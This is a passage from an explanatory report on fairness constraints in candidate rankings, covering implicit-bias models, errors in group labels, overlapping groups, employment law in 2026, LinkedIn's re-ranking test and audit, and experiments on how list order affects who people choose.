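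If the scores are right, every loss described so far supports the critics' claim that these rules put weaker candidates ahead of stronger ones. But if the scores understate one group's ability, a rule that lowers the total score can raise the true quality of the list.

*Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when this happens. It studies the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2002 and many companies have since copied. The rule requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for a head coaching job.

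In one model, a committee picks the best few applicants as finalists. Everyone's true potential comes from the same power-law distribution, in which a few people have far more potential than the rest. The committee judges majority candidates correctly but divides every minority candidate's potential by a fixed factor. If all the finalists come from the majority, the rule replaces the lowest-ranked one with the best minority candidate. The committee rates this candidate below the finalist being replaced, and the question is whether the candidate's true potential is higher on average.

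Whether the rule raises expected quality depends on the committee's bias, the number of minority candidates, the number of finalists and the shape of the power law. The table shows how large the bias factor must be for this to happen, assuming many applicants and a power law in which doubling the level of potential cuts the number of people who reach it to a quarter.

| Minority candidates, compared with majority candidates | Two finalists | Five finalists |
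|---|---|---|
| As many | 1.85 | 1.2 |
| Half as many | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| A quarter as many | never | 1.7 |

With two finalists, the rule helps only if the bias is severe. If there are a quarter as many minority candidates as majority candidates, it can't help, since the best minority candidate is on average no better than the second-best majority candidate. With five finalists, the person the rule replaces is weaker, so the rule can help even when the bias is much smaller. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that adding finalists never turns a helpful rule into a harmful one.

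*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) cites research on managerial jobs in which women had to show about twice as much evidence of competence as men. At a factor of 2, the rule helps in every case in the table with five finalists, but with two finalists it helps only if there are as many women as men.

Celis and colleagues extend the model from a few finalists to a whole ranking. They show that some table of prefix minimums always recovers the best true ranking, whatever the bias. The table lists how many members of each group the true ranking has in each prefix. A uniform bias doesn't change the order within a group, so if each place goes to the right group, it also goes to the right person. But writing this table requires knowing the true ranking.

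A simpler rule works if both groups have the same distribution of true quality. The true ranking is then like a random shuffle of the two groups, so on average each prefix contains them in proportion to their shares of the pool. Setting the underrated group's minimum at its share recovers nearly all the quality lost to bias in a long list, without anyone needing to know how large the bias is.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for 100 places, and true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. If evaluators rate women at 80% of their true quality or less, nearly all the places go to men, and the average quality of those chosen is 0.90. Reserving half the places for women raises it to 0.95. If only 250 of the 1,000 applicants are women, reserving a quarter of the places for them raises the average less, from 0.93 to 0.95.

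The proof assumes that true quality is uniformly distributed, that the two groups don't overlap, and that each group has at least as many candidates as there are places. It also assumes that attention falls gently down the list, as on the logarithmic curve. The rule still worked in simulations with Indian engineering exam scores and citation counts, whose distributions were not uniform. Minimums up to the group's share of the pool raised true quality when there was bias and reduced it only slightly when there was none.

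Another experiment in the same paper shows that requiring a proportional share can lower quality. Women were 25% of exam takers in 2009 but had lower scores on average. Celis and colleagues assumed that the scores understated women's ability and raised them until the average matched men's. With the adjusted scores, the best minimum share of women for 10,000 university places was 15%, and minimums above about 19% lowered the average quality.

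A likely reason is that women's scores were less spread out than men's. Two groups can have the same average and still have different shares of the top few percent. A proportional minimum maximizes quality only if the groups also match near the top, which is hard to check when the scores are in doubt.

The later paper *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* argues that, contrary to what these models assume, unconscious human bias is unlikely to be systematic. If evaluators misjudge some members of a group more than others, the order within the group is wrong as well, and a group minimum cannot correct that.

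*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) instead considers scores that are noisier for one group but not lower on average. The top of the list then fills up with people whose scores were too high by luck, mostly from the group with noisier scores. The other group loses places even though nobody has underrated it. A minimum can still help, but the group that needs it may be the one the evaluators know best.

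The rules may also affect the bias itself. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the concern that widespread use of the Rooney Rule could lead firms to consider weaker minority candidates, which would reinforce stereotypes. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) models a panel that updates its beliefs after learning the true quality of the people it selected. In such a model, the rule can reduce bias only if the people selected because of it are better than the panel expected.

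An organisation that judges a rule by its own biased scores will always find a loss of quality, though it may be small. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) simulates hiring from biased signals. With a bias factor of 0.7, where 1 means no bias, a rule that gave both groups the same chance of selection on average reduced quality, as measured by those signals, by less than 6%.

These constraints don't help if the person making the final decision is unwilling to choose people from the protected group. Celis and colleagues point out that a biased manager can interview everyone on a balanced list and still hire nobody from that group.

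### When qualified candidates run out

A minimum lowers the list's quality more when the protected group's pool is smaller, because filling it means going further down that pool. Suppose a list of 20 must include six protected candidates, the other group has 100 candidates, and quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1 in both groups. With 20 protected candidates, the sixth-best has an expected quality of 0.71, and the minimum lowers the list's total quality by about 2%. With eight protected candidates, the sixth-best has an expected quality of 0.33, and the loss is about 8%. In both cases, the last person admitted from the other group has an expected quality of about 0.86.

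If the pool is smaller still, no list can meet the minimum. With a 30% target and four protected candidates, the proportional prefix rule can be met only for the first 16 places, because the 17th requires a fifth candidate. A rule of three per page fails on page two.

A group can also run out early if many of its strong members are placed near the top. Gorantla and colleagues guarantee the group shares only while no group can run out. With 60 protected items, a 30% minimum and no maximum, the guarantee covers the first 60 places, although 60 items spread evenly would be enough for 200. A maximum would save some of them for later pages by moving strong members of the group down.

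What the software does at this point affects who gets a place. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* says that the algorithm should report that no permitted list exists. Gorantla and colleagues' algorithm fills the remaining places with whoever is left, and LinkedIn's developers suggest taking candidates from the next-best group. A recruiter who sees only the finished list can't tell whether the rule still applied at the bottom unless the software marks where the rule stopped applying.

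## Who sets the shares, and what if group labels are wrong, missing or overlapping?

Every rule described so far takes the target share as given, but someone has to choose it. Suppose a company is hiring engineers in a country where half the adults are women. Women are 30% of the people with the right degree and 20% of the company's 40 applicants. The company could also face a legal quota of 40% or set its own goal of 25%.

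| Source of the target | Target | First woman by place | Proportional minimum in first 10 | Proportional minimum in first 20 | FA*IR's uncorrected minimum in first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50% | 2 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Legal quota | 40% | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Qualified people | 30% | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Company's own goal | 25% | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Applicants | 20% | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Only eight women applied, so the company can't meet the population target beyond place 17. The 40% quota puts all eight in the top 20, whatever their scores.

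A target based on applicants is the easiest to meet, but it carries over any imbalance in who applied. If the job advertisement reached few women, their low share carries over into the list. A target based on the population makes the employer compensate for gaps that may have opened at school. A target based on qualified people lies in between, and someone has to decide what counts as qualified.

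Pool-based targets also assume that the groups should do equally well. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues make this assumption and treat any significant departure from the pool's make-up as a sign of unfairness. They give ranking by height as a case where a difference between men and women could be justified.

Some rules set shares without regard to the makeup of the pool. Equal representation, for example, gives each of *n* groups a share of 1/*n*. One dataset of chess players is 18% non-White, but a ranking that represents White men, White women, non-White men and non-White women equally must give non-White players half the places.

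### What employment law allows

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 governs discrimination in hiring, and two parts of it are in tension. Under the first, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains, an employer can be liable for "disparate impact" if a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected class. A ranking by score can have this effect even if nobody intended it.

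The second limits the use of group membership itself. Title VII protects each individual, so a man can bring a claim if an employer moves a lower-scoring woman above him because she is a woman. Since 1991, the statute has also barred employers from adjusting the results of employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a list harms a group, the employer may therefore have to change its selection method, but it has no general permission to repair the list with a quota.

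The federal government changed its position on both parts in 2026. On June 9, the US Justice Department published an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII against private employers, are unconstitutional. The department argued that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, people who bring a claim must prove that a specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome and identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer and produces less inequality.

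The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. It leaves private and state-law claims in place (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

Later that month, the EEOC (2026) voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, which had supported decisions that took race, sex or national origin into account. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith. The Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary plans, *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), still stand (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026).

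The EEOC also planned to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines on selection procedures, which are the source of the four-fifths rule. National Law Review reported that the final decision was projected for November 2026.

These changes make it riskier for a US employer to use a group minimum to build a list than to test one, because only building the list moves people based on their group. The June opinion also complicates the choice of whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

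EU law allows more, within limits. Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states give the under-represented sex specific advantages at work. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that could put a sufficiently qualified candidate ahead of a better-qualified one. But in *Badeck* (2000), it accepted a rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in sectors where they were under-represented.

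A 2022 directive on company boards takes a similar approach. It gave large listed companies until June 30, 2026 to have the under-represented sex hold 40% of non-executive directorships or 33% of all directorships. Companies that have not met the target must prefer a candidate of that sex, but only when candidates are equally qualified. A ranking algorithm that moves someone with 70 points above someone with 80 goes well beyond a tie-break, so it matters whether the list decides who gets an interview or who gets the job.

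### How wrong labels weaken a count

A rule counts labels, and the labels may be wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates belong to the protected group and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. On average, 27 of the 30 members are labeled correctly, and seven of the other 70 candidates are wrongly labeled as protected. Of the 34 people with the protected label, 79% belong to the group. The other three members make up about 5% of the 66 people without the label.

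A list of 20 with six protected labels then contains about 5.4 members of the group on average:

```
6 × 0.794 + 14 × 0.045 = 5.4
```

The chance that it really contains six or more is only 47%. This assumes that the errors have nothing to do with the scores.

The damage is much greater if the scores put the protected group at the bottom, which is when a minimum matters most. In the extreme case, all 70 other candidates outscore all 30 protected ones. The algorithm fills the six reserved places with the highest scorers who have the protected label. All six are among the seven people labeled protected by mistake, so the list meets the minimum without including anyone from the group. Even a small error rate can cause this, because mislabeled people still score like the group they actually belong to.

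### Re-ranking with inferred race and gender

Many organisations have no group labels, so they infer them. US lenders and health insurers use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race and ethnicity from surname and address. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested what happens when a ranking algorithm relies on inferences of this kind.

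One study used DetConstSort, the LinkedIn algorithm that meets every group's minimum at every prefix, with five tools that infer group labels. Four of the tools guess ethnicity or gender from names, and the fifth guesses both from photographs. The tools tended to misclassify members of minorities as White.

In simulations with lists of 300, the results became less fair as the inferred group labels became less accurate. Sometimes the re-ranked list was less fair than the list sorted by score alone. Quality, measured by NDCG, barely changed, so a team that monitored only quality would not have noticed.

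The three case studies covered 3,251 chess players, 3,308 US startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes. Gender was self-identified. Three crowd workers judged race from each photograph and the majority decided, so the "correct" race labels reflect how people look to others.

- **Chess players.** All the re-rankings based on inferred labels were much less fair than the one based on correct labels, and one was less fair than the original list. One tool labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and Hispanic men ended up with a smaller share of the places than they had originally. High-scoring men labelled as women took places meant for women, who received less attention than before the re-ranking.
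- **Startup founders.** The original list was already fairly balanced. The tools classified five people as Hispanic men, and all five were White or Asian. Another error helped a group: after a tool missed three high-scoring Black men, the algorithm moved two low-scoring Black men close to the top.
- **Equestrian athletes.** The inferred labels brought the list close to the best possible result on average, but Asian men remained under-represented with most of the tools. The exception was a tool that identified six of the seven correctly.

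With groups as small as seven, one or two errors can decide a group's result, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to other lists. The direction of the chess result is more informative, because it follows from how the algorithm selects high scorers. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson advise against using inferred labels in these algorithms unless the labels are extremely accurate.

### Using probabilities instead of labels

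An inference tool usually gives a probability, such as a 79% chance that someone belongs to a group. Turning this into a yes or no discards information. In *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Vishnoi keep the probabilities and limit each group's expected count in every prefix, which is the sum of its members' probabilities:

```
sum of probabilities over the first k places  ≤  maximum(k) × (1 + tolerance(k))
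```

In the example with 10% errors, each protected label adds 0.794 to the expected number of group members, and every other label adds 0.045. A list of 20 needs seven protected labels to bring the expected number to at least six, and with seven it is 6.1.

The tolerance is necessary because some errors are unavoidable. Suppose every candidate is equally likely to belong to either of two groups, and each group may have only one of the first two places. Whatever the order, both places go to the same group half the time. With 20 places, a rule that holds with 90% probability has to allow either group up to 14, which is 40% above an equal share. With 100 places, it has to allow up to 58, or 16% above. The tolerance can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√*k* as the number of places *k* grows.

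Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that the best list under their rule keeps within a tolerance of this kind with high probability. Its quality is at least that of any list meeting a slightly tighter version of the requirement. They also prove that no method can guarantee a much smaller tolerance. Finding the best list exactly is NP-hard, so their algorithm first lets candidates share places, which makes the problem easy, and then randomly rounds the result to an ordinary list.

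The theorem guarantees little for short lists. Its tolerance is 12 × ln(2*np*/δ) × √(1/*U*), where *n* is the list's length, *p* the number of groups, δ the accepted chance of failure and *U* the smallest group maximum. For 25 places, two groups and a 10% chance of failure, the tolerance at the last place is about 23, or 2,300%. A group limited to 12.5 places could then have 300, more than the list contains. In their experiments, Mehrotra and Vishnoi replaced the first two factors with 1/20, which gives a tolerance of 1.4%. For lists of this length, the evidence comes from those experiments.

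The experiments ranked 25 items out of up to 500, with equal representation as the target. The score compares the groups' counts after every fifth place, with more weight near the top, and 1 is the fairest score.

| Data | Methods that treat the labels as correct | Probabilities, limit on the whole list only | Probabilities, limit on every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, two groups | up to 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
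| Image search results for occupations | up to 0.77 | up to 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Chess players, four groups | 0.61 | up to 0.53 | 0.67 |

In the simulation, 40% of the labels for the minority group were wrong, compared with 10% for the majority. When their limits were strict, the methods that treated the labels as correct did worse than unconstrained ranking by score, which reached 0.75. On the chess data, every method did better than unconstrained ranking.

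The probabilities were far from accurate in the last two tests. Only 31% of the chess players given more than a 75% chance of being non-White men actually were. The new method still did modestly better than the simpler methods.

The model's weakness for rankings is its assumption that each person's probability is correct given everything the ranking uses, including the score. In the extreme example above, a protected label means a 79% chance of membership on average, but for the six highest scorers with that label the chance is zero. An algorithm that used 79% for all of them would predict 5.4 members in the list, but there would be none. Probabilities from names or photographs need checking separately among high and low scorers.

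### Measuring and ranking without labels

An auditor who wants to know only how many members of a group are in a list doesn't need to know who they are. Jaenich, Moreo and Fabris (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, use a technique called quantification, which estimates a group's share directly instead of counting predicted labels. Its simplest form corrects the count for known error rates:

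```
true share = (labelled share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

(0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.30
```

Here, the correction turns 34 protected labels among 100 candidates into the correct share of 30%. But it works only if the tool's error rates are the same in the list as in the data used to measure them. In the extreme example, six of the top 20 candidates are labelled protected, so the corrected estimate would be 25%, although the true share is zero. Jaenich and colleagues designed their estimator for several groups and many searches, and found it more accurate than existing methods.

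Wrong labels can also affect the model that produces the scores. Some training methods try to make a model equally good at ranking positive cases above negative ones in every group, and earlier work on them assumed that the group labels were correct. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) shows that errors in these labels make the trained models less fair, with examples from socioeconomic data and deepfake detection.

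It is also possible to re-rank without any labels. *Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute* (2024) does this by adding random variation to a ranking:

1. Start with a central ranking, such as one sorted by score within a weak fairness rule.
2. Draw several random rankings from the Mallows model, which makes a ranking less likely the more pairs it puts in a different order from the central one.
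3. Keep the draw that does best on a chosen measure, such as quality.

The second step doesn't use group labels, so label errors can't affect it, and it may help groups that nobody thought to protect. But it doesn't guarantee any group a minimum. Even a complete shuffle of 20 items, six of them protected, misses the proportional minimum in at least one prefix 52% of the time. Smaller variations stay closer to the original order, and choosing the draw with the highest quality brings the result closer to the ranking by score.

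The other option is to ask people which groups they belong to. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson point out that the categories on the form determine which groups can benefit, and that the right question depends on the purpose. Airbnb, for example, uses perceived race to look for discrimination by hosts, because hosts react to what they see. If people are reluctant to answer, or if someone could misuse the data, the designers should ask whether to rank people by algorithm at all. Patro and colleagues say the legal obstacles to fair ranking include privacy rules, limits on how long companies may keep data, and requirements to collect as little as possible.

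### Groups that overlap

Even if the labels are correct, there is still a problem when people belong to several groups. Suppose half the places should go to women and 30% to members of an ethnic minority. In the list below, W is a woman from the ethnic majority, M is a man from the ethnic majority and m is a man from the ethnic minority.

```
place    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
         M  W  m  W  M  W  m  W  m  W
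```

The list meets the proportional minimum and maximum for women and for the minority at every prefix. It contains no minority women.

| First ten places | Majority | Minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Men | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

One remedy is to give each combination of groups its own target. If minority women should have 15% of the places, the proportional minimum requires at least one in the first seven places. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson defined their groups this way and noted that fairness for each combination implies fairness for the broader groups.

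Meeting exact shares for each subgroup also meets the combined share for the larger group, but rounding down can break this. With minimums of 15% each for minority women and minority men, the first ten places need only one of each. A list with two minority members can therefore pass, although the 30% target for the minority as a whole requires three. An operator who cares about both levels has to set minimums for both.

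The number of combinations also grows quickly. Two genders, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups with an average share of 2.5%. A group of that size is not guaranteed a place until position 40.

The multi-group version of FA*IR works with separate groups like these. Mehrotra and Vishnoi allow groups to overlap, but their rankings meet the limits only approximately, as in their basic method.

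### When permitted lists are hard to find

Celis and colleagues prove that deciding whether a permitted list exists is NP-hard once items can have three or more attributes. For example, if each candidate speaks three languages and the rule allows at most one speaker of each language, a permitted list of ten is a set of ten candidates, no two of whom share a language. Finding such a set is a well-known hard problem and a special case of the ranking problem.

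Accepting small violations does not help in general either. For any fixed factor, it is NP-hard to tell whether a permitted list exists or every list breaks some limit by more than that factor.

The problem is hard when there are many combinations of attributes. As with separate groups, the only decision is which combination gets each place. Celis and colleagues use this to find the best list exactly, but the number of cases can be as high as the list's length raised to the number of combinations. For 20 places, two genders and two ethnic groups, that is up to 20⁴, or 160,000 cases. Adding three age bands makes 12 combinations and up to 20¹² cases, or about four million billion.

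For larger problems, they offer a fast approximate method for rules that set only maximums. It goes through every pairing of an item with a position, from most to least valuable, makes each placement that breaks no limit, and then fills the gaps. If items have at most three attributes, the list has at least one fifth of the highest possible value, and no group exceeds twice its maximum.

Doubling the upper limits can remove a minimum. If women must have at least three of ten places, men are limited to seven. Doubling that limit gives 14, so a list of ten men is still within the guarantee. The same happens for any minimum share up to one half. Celis and colleagues expect smaller violations in practice, because the worst cases need very valuable items with many attributes.

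Their guarantee also requires that, for each place, there are at least as many suitable items as the list has places. An item is suitable for a place if the limit for every group it belongs to rises there. Celis and colleagues say this is almost never a problem in practice, but the usual limits on two equal groups don't meet the condition. If men and women may each fill at most half of the first k places, rounded up, for every k, both limits are one for the first place and still one for the first two, so neither rises at place 2.

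Block rules have the same difficulties. The hardness proof needs only a limit on the whole list, so it also applies to a single page. Ghosh, Du and colleagues report that their method for reordering a stream does not extend to several attributes at once, and that they are still working on the problem.

Their method estimates how many fair pages it can build by counting the items in each group, and this estimate can be too high when groups overlap. Suppose each page of five needs two women and three men, and also two minority and three majority creators. The supply is ten majority women and 15 minority men. Counted one group at a time, this is enough for three pages. But any page with three men has three minority creators, so no page can be fair.

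Treating each combination as a separate group would let the existing method run, but the shares would be smaller and there would be more ways to round them. Two genders and five ethnic groups make ten combinations, whose shares can be rounded up or down in up to 2¹⁰ (1,024) ways. Checking a page is much easier than building one because it takes one count per group, however much the groups overlap. A platform can therefore detect an unfair page even when it has no practical way to repair it.

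## What happened when such constraints were tried with real users?

In 2018, LinkedIn tried a proportional prefix constraint on hundreds of thousands of recruiters. The lists became much more balanced, and recruiters contacted about as many candidates as before. The published results don't show whether more women got jobs. Outside researchers have audited LinkedIn's lists and run experiments in which people chose candidates from lists that varied in order or in the share of women. None of these trials used a window constraint.

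### LinkedIn's live test

Geyik and colleagues ran the test for three weeks on Recruiter, LinkedIn's search tool for employers. A randomly chosen half of the users saw candidates ranked by a model's estimate of how likely they were to lead to a successful hire. The other half saw lists that DetGreedy had re-ranked to meet gender targets. The targets for each search were the shares of men and women among all matching candidates. For example, if 40% of the matching accountants were women, about 40% of every prefix would be women.

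The re-ranking ran last because other rules also changed the list. One removed people who already worked at the recruiter's company, and removing anyone after the re-ranking could leave group counts that no longer met the constraints.

| Measure | Ranked by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | baseline | within 1% |
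| Messages that got a positive reply | baseline | within 1% |

A search counted as representative if each gender had at least its proportional minimum in every prefix. Based on the MinSkew figures, the worse-off gender typically had about 77% of its target share in the top 100 before the re-ranking and 99% after it. Neither difference in messages was statistically significant, and LinkedIn extended the re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide.

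The almost threefold rise in representative searches exaggerates how biased the old lists were, because random lists also often miss a proportional minimum somewhere. MinSkew is better evidence. With a target between 30% and 50%, a random top 100 from a large pool would average about −0.09, and the old ranking was almost three times as far below zero.

According to MIT Technology Review (2021), LinkedIn's matching favoured men partly because they list more skills at a lower level of proficiency than women do and often engage more aggressively with recruiters. The same article reports that Monster, a rival job site, did not correct for bias the way LinkedIn did.

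The test doesn't answer the most important question, whether recruiters contacted more women. Recruiters could have sent the same number of messages while writing to more women, or while scrolling past the women to reach the same men. LinkedIn didn't publish the messages, interviews and hires for each gender, which would be needed to tell these apart. The average MinSkew also doesn't show how often women were the gender that fell short.

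### A prefix rule described as a page rule

When LinkedIn launched the feature in October 2018, the trade press described it as a rule applied to each page of results. Recruiter's *LinkedIn launches new tools and upgrades products* (2018) gives the example of a search that matches 6,500 engineers, 40% of them women. Women would then make up 40% of each page.

With 25 results on a page, the two descriptions agree in this case, because 40% of 25 is ten and the two-sided prefix rule also puts exactly ten women on every page. If 33% of the matching candidates were women, their share of a page would be 8.25 places, and the prefix rule would allow a second page with one woman fewer than a page rule requires.

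### What outsiders found in 2025

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) ran 78 different searches between December 2024 and May 2025 and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates. They worked without LinkedIn's knowledge and used Recruiter Lite, a limited version of the tool. They inferred gender from first names, and these labels matched their own judgement for 95% of the 5,700 profiles they checked.

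Forty of the searches were for general job titles such as "civil engineer". The other 38 imitated real vacancies, with search terms that a language model generated from job advertisements. The auditors narrowed these searches until LinkedIn returned no more than about 1,000 people, so they could read each list to the end and use its share of women as the target.

Representation was measured by prefix. In nearly every vacancy search analysed, women had less than their share of the first 25 places. The gap was close to zero after about place 75.

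The auditors infer from the shrinking gap that LinkedIn probably still applies some gender-aware re-ranking, which works less well at the top. The gap is weak evidence for this, because any list's prefix share has to reach the overall share by the last place. In six of the eight searches with the most complete data, the whole list had fewer than 170 people, so the first 100 places covered at least 60% of the candidates and the gap would have shrunk even without a rule.

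The shortfall at the top is more informative, because it would always be less than one woman in the first 25 places if LinkedIn were applying its 2019 rule with the same labels and the same target. The auditors found that the average MinSkew was significantly lower than LinkedIn's figure of −0.011 at places 25, 50, 75 and 100.

That test is stricter than it looks. With a 30% target, even the best possible first page of 25 has a MinSkew of about −0.03, because the target works out to 7.5 women and the page can only have 7 or 8. A randomly ordered page would average about −0.2. Failing the test therefore shows that the lists were less balanced than LinkedIn had reported, but not that they were biased. The evidence of bias is that women were consistently the underrepresented group, and remained so at the very top of the lists after the auditors subtracted the skew that rounding makes unavoidable.

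Women's skew also varied much more than men's, from about −1.5 to +1.5 compared with −0.4 to +0.4. If women are the smaller group, group size explains much of this difference. On a page of ten that meets a 20% target for women, replacing one woman with a man halves the women's share but raises the men's by only an eighth.

The skew also had dips and peaks near places 25, 50 and 75, where LinkedIn's pages end. Behzad and colleagues suggest that some other optimisation may take place at those points. Sorting each page by score after the re-ranking can't explain the shortfall at place 25, because it doesn't change how many women are on the page.

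Several other explanations remain:

- Recruiter Lite hides the details of people more than three connections away from the user. The auditors skipped these profiles, although the skew analysis used only the 12 searches in which they made up less than 1% of the list.
- LinkedIn may label some people's gender differently. A list that is balanced by its labels could then look unbalanced by the auditors' labels. Random errors in the auditors' own labels would tend to hide a gap, not create one.
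- LinkedIn may have changed the algorithm since 2019, or it may treat users of the full Recruiter product differently.

The auditors also repeated many searches over five days and recorded who had left the top of the list. Women dropped out of the first 25 and the first 50 places about seven percentage points more often than men. Prefix counts would miss this problem, because a prefix rule fixes how many women are in those places each day but not whether they are the same women. Someone who appears only briefly has less chance of being noticed. The auditors couldn't tell whether people dropped out because they had found a job or because the algorithm had moved them.

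LinkedIn had no published rule on race for the auditors to check. Only about 6% of its US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. LinkedIn estimates probabilities for the rest to measure fairness in aggregate, then discards them. The auditors inferred race from names, and their labels matched human judgement only 72% of the time, even with two categories.

### Changing the search instead of the order

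LinkedIn's rule bases the share of women in the ranking on their share of the candidates who match the search, so it can't help when few women match. If women are 3.5% of the matching candidates, their share among US plumbers, the first woman need not appear until place 29, on the second page.

LinkedIn announced "Diversity Nudges" in August 2022 (Thier, 2022, *Corporate America is still too male*). When one gender dominates a search, a notification shows the recruiter the ratio of men to women (LinkedIn, *Improve Gender Representation in Your Candidate Pools with These Diversity Features*). LinkedIn also suggests changes to the search filters that would bring in more of the other gender. The nudge applies to the whole pool of results, not to any prefix or page, and the recruiter can ignore it. Behzad and colleagues never saw one in their searches, though that may be a limitation of Recruiter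 Lite.

### Does moving women up change who people choose?

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested the question in their paper's title, *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, which LinkedIn had not done. They recruited 1,079 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to act as employers. Each participant saw three lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and picked four from each list in order of preference. The jobs were moving assistance, event staffing and shopping.

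Every list had seven men and three women, and the participants saw all ten workers without scrolling. Some saw them in TaskRabbit's order, some in random order and some in an order re-ranked by a prefix rule with a target of 42% women, which was women's share of TaskRabbit's workers. The participants could see each worker's number of completed jobs, reviews and reliability.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit order | First choice: random | First choice: re-ranked | All four: TaskRabbit order | All four: random | All four: re-ranked |
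|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Women made up 30% of every list. Re-ranking raised their share of participants' first choices by 7 to 17 percentage points, but their share of all four choices by only 2 to 5. Position had the most effect on the first choice. By the fourth, participants had usually considered workers further down the list.

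Random order achieved between half and two thirds of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from no longer having the women near the bottom. Each version of the lists had only about 180 participants, so the remaining differences of one or two points between random and re-ranked lists in the last columns could easily be due to chance.

The re-ranked list in the experiment placed women slightly higher than LinkedIn's DetGreedy algorithm would have. They were at places 2, 4 and 6, whereas following DetGreedy's steps with the scores in the paper puts them at places 3, 5 and 8 in all three sets of workers.

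The three sets show when the order made a difference. Each row averages the results for the three jobs.

| Set | Women's places in TaskRabbit's order | Women's records compared with men's | Women among the four choices: TaskRabbit order | Women among the four choices: re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 7, 10 | far fewer completed jobs | 18% | 22% |
| 2 | 6, 8, 10 | as good or better | 46% | 47% |
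| 3 | 8, 9, 10 | similar, with almost no experience on either side | 18% | 24% |

In the third set, the women held the same places as the protected group on the first page of List B. That order would satisfy a page rule with a 30% target, since three of the ten workers are women. Moving the same women to places 2, 4 and 6 raised their share of first choices from 5% to 14%. People favoured the workers at the top even when they could see the whole page, so a page count alone did not protect the women.

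In the first set, the women's thinner records put them at a disadvantage wherever they were ranked. In the second set, the women had good records and participants already chose them about half the time, so re-ranking had little to correct.

Preferences about the job also limited the effect. Of their four choices, participants picked on average 1.06 women for moving assistance, compared with 1.24 for event staffing and 1.23 for shopping. When Sühr and colleagues swapped the genders, giving each list three men and seven women, re-ranking raised the men's share of the choices by 2 to 5 percentage points, about as much as it had raised the women's.

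About one in eight of the participants whose comments the researchers sampled said they had tried to choose equal numbers of men and women. Others favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in the next. Most participants said they had not considered gender at all.

The participants were crowd workers earning less than a dollar, not recruiters with a vacancy. The instructions also told them that the ranking algorithm had analysed each ranked worker's full résumé, which gave them a reason to trust the order. A recruiter who trusts the ranking less might respond less to a change in it. But real lists are much longer than ten, and moving someone from page three to page one probably matters more than moving them from place 8 to place 2.

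### Changing how many women are on the list

In *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019), Peng, Nushi and colleagues showed more than 4,900 participants eight fictional candidates each, in random order, for one of 14 professions. Women made up 25%, 50% or 75% of each list, and participants ranked the four candidates they would recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned names and pronouns at random, so that the men and women were equally qualified on average. Each list was like a single page with a fixed number of women, and the study did not test prefix rules.

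If participants ignored gender, women's share of the recommendations would match their share of the list. The researchers found this match in seven professions, including plumbing, software engineering and neurology, at all three shares they used.

The table shows results for lists with four men and four women.

| Profession | Women in the profession | Women among the four choices | Women among first choices |
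|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 3.5% | 50% | 46% |
| Software engineer | 19.3% | 53% | 47% |
| Urologist | 8.7% | 47% | 53% |
| Dermatologist | 48.9% | 45% | 45% |
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57.0% | 60% | 59% |
| Nanny | 94.0% | 58% | 53% |

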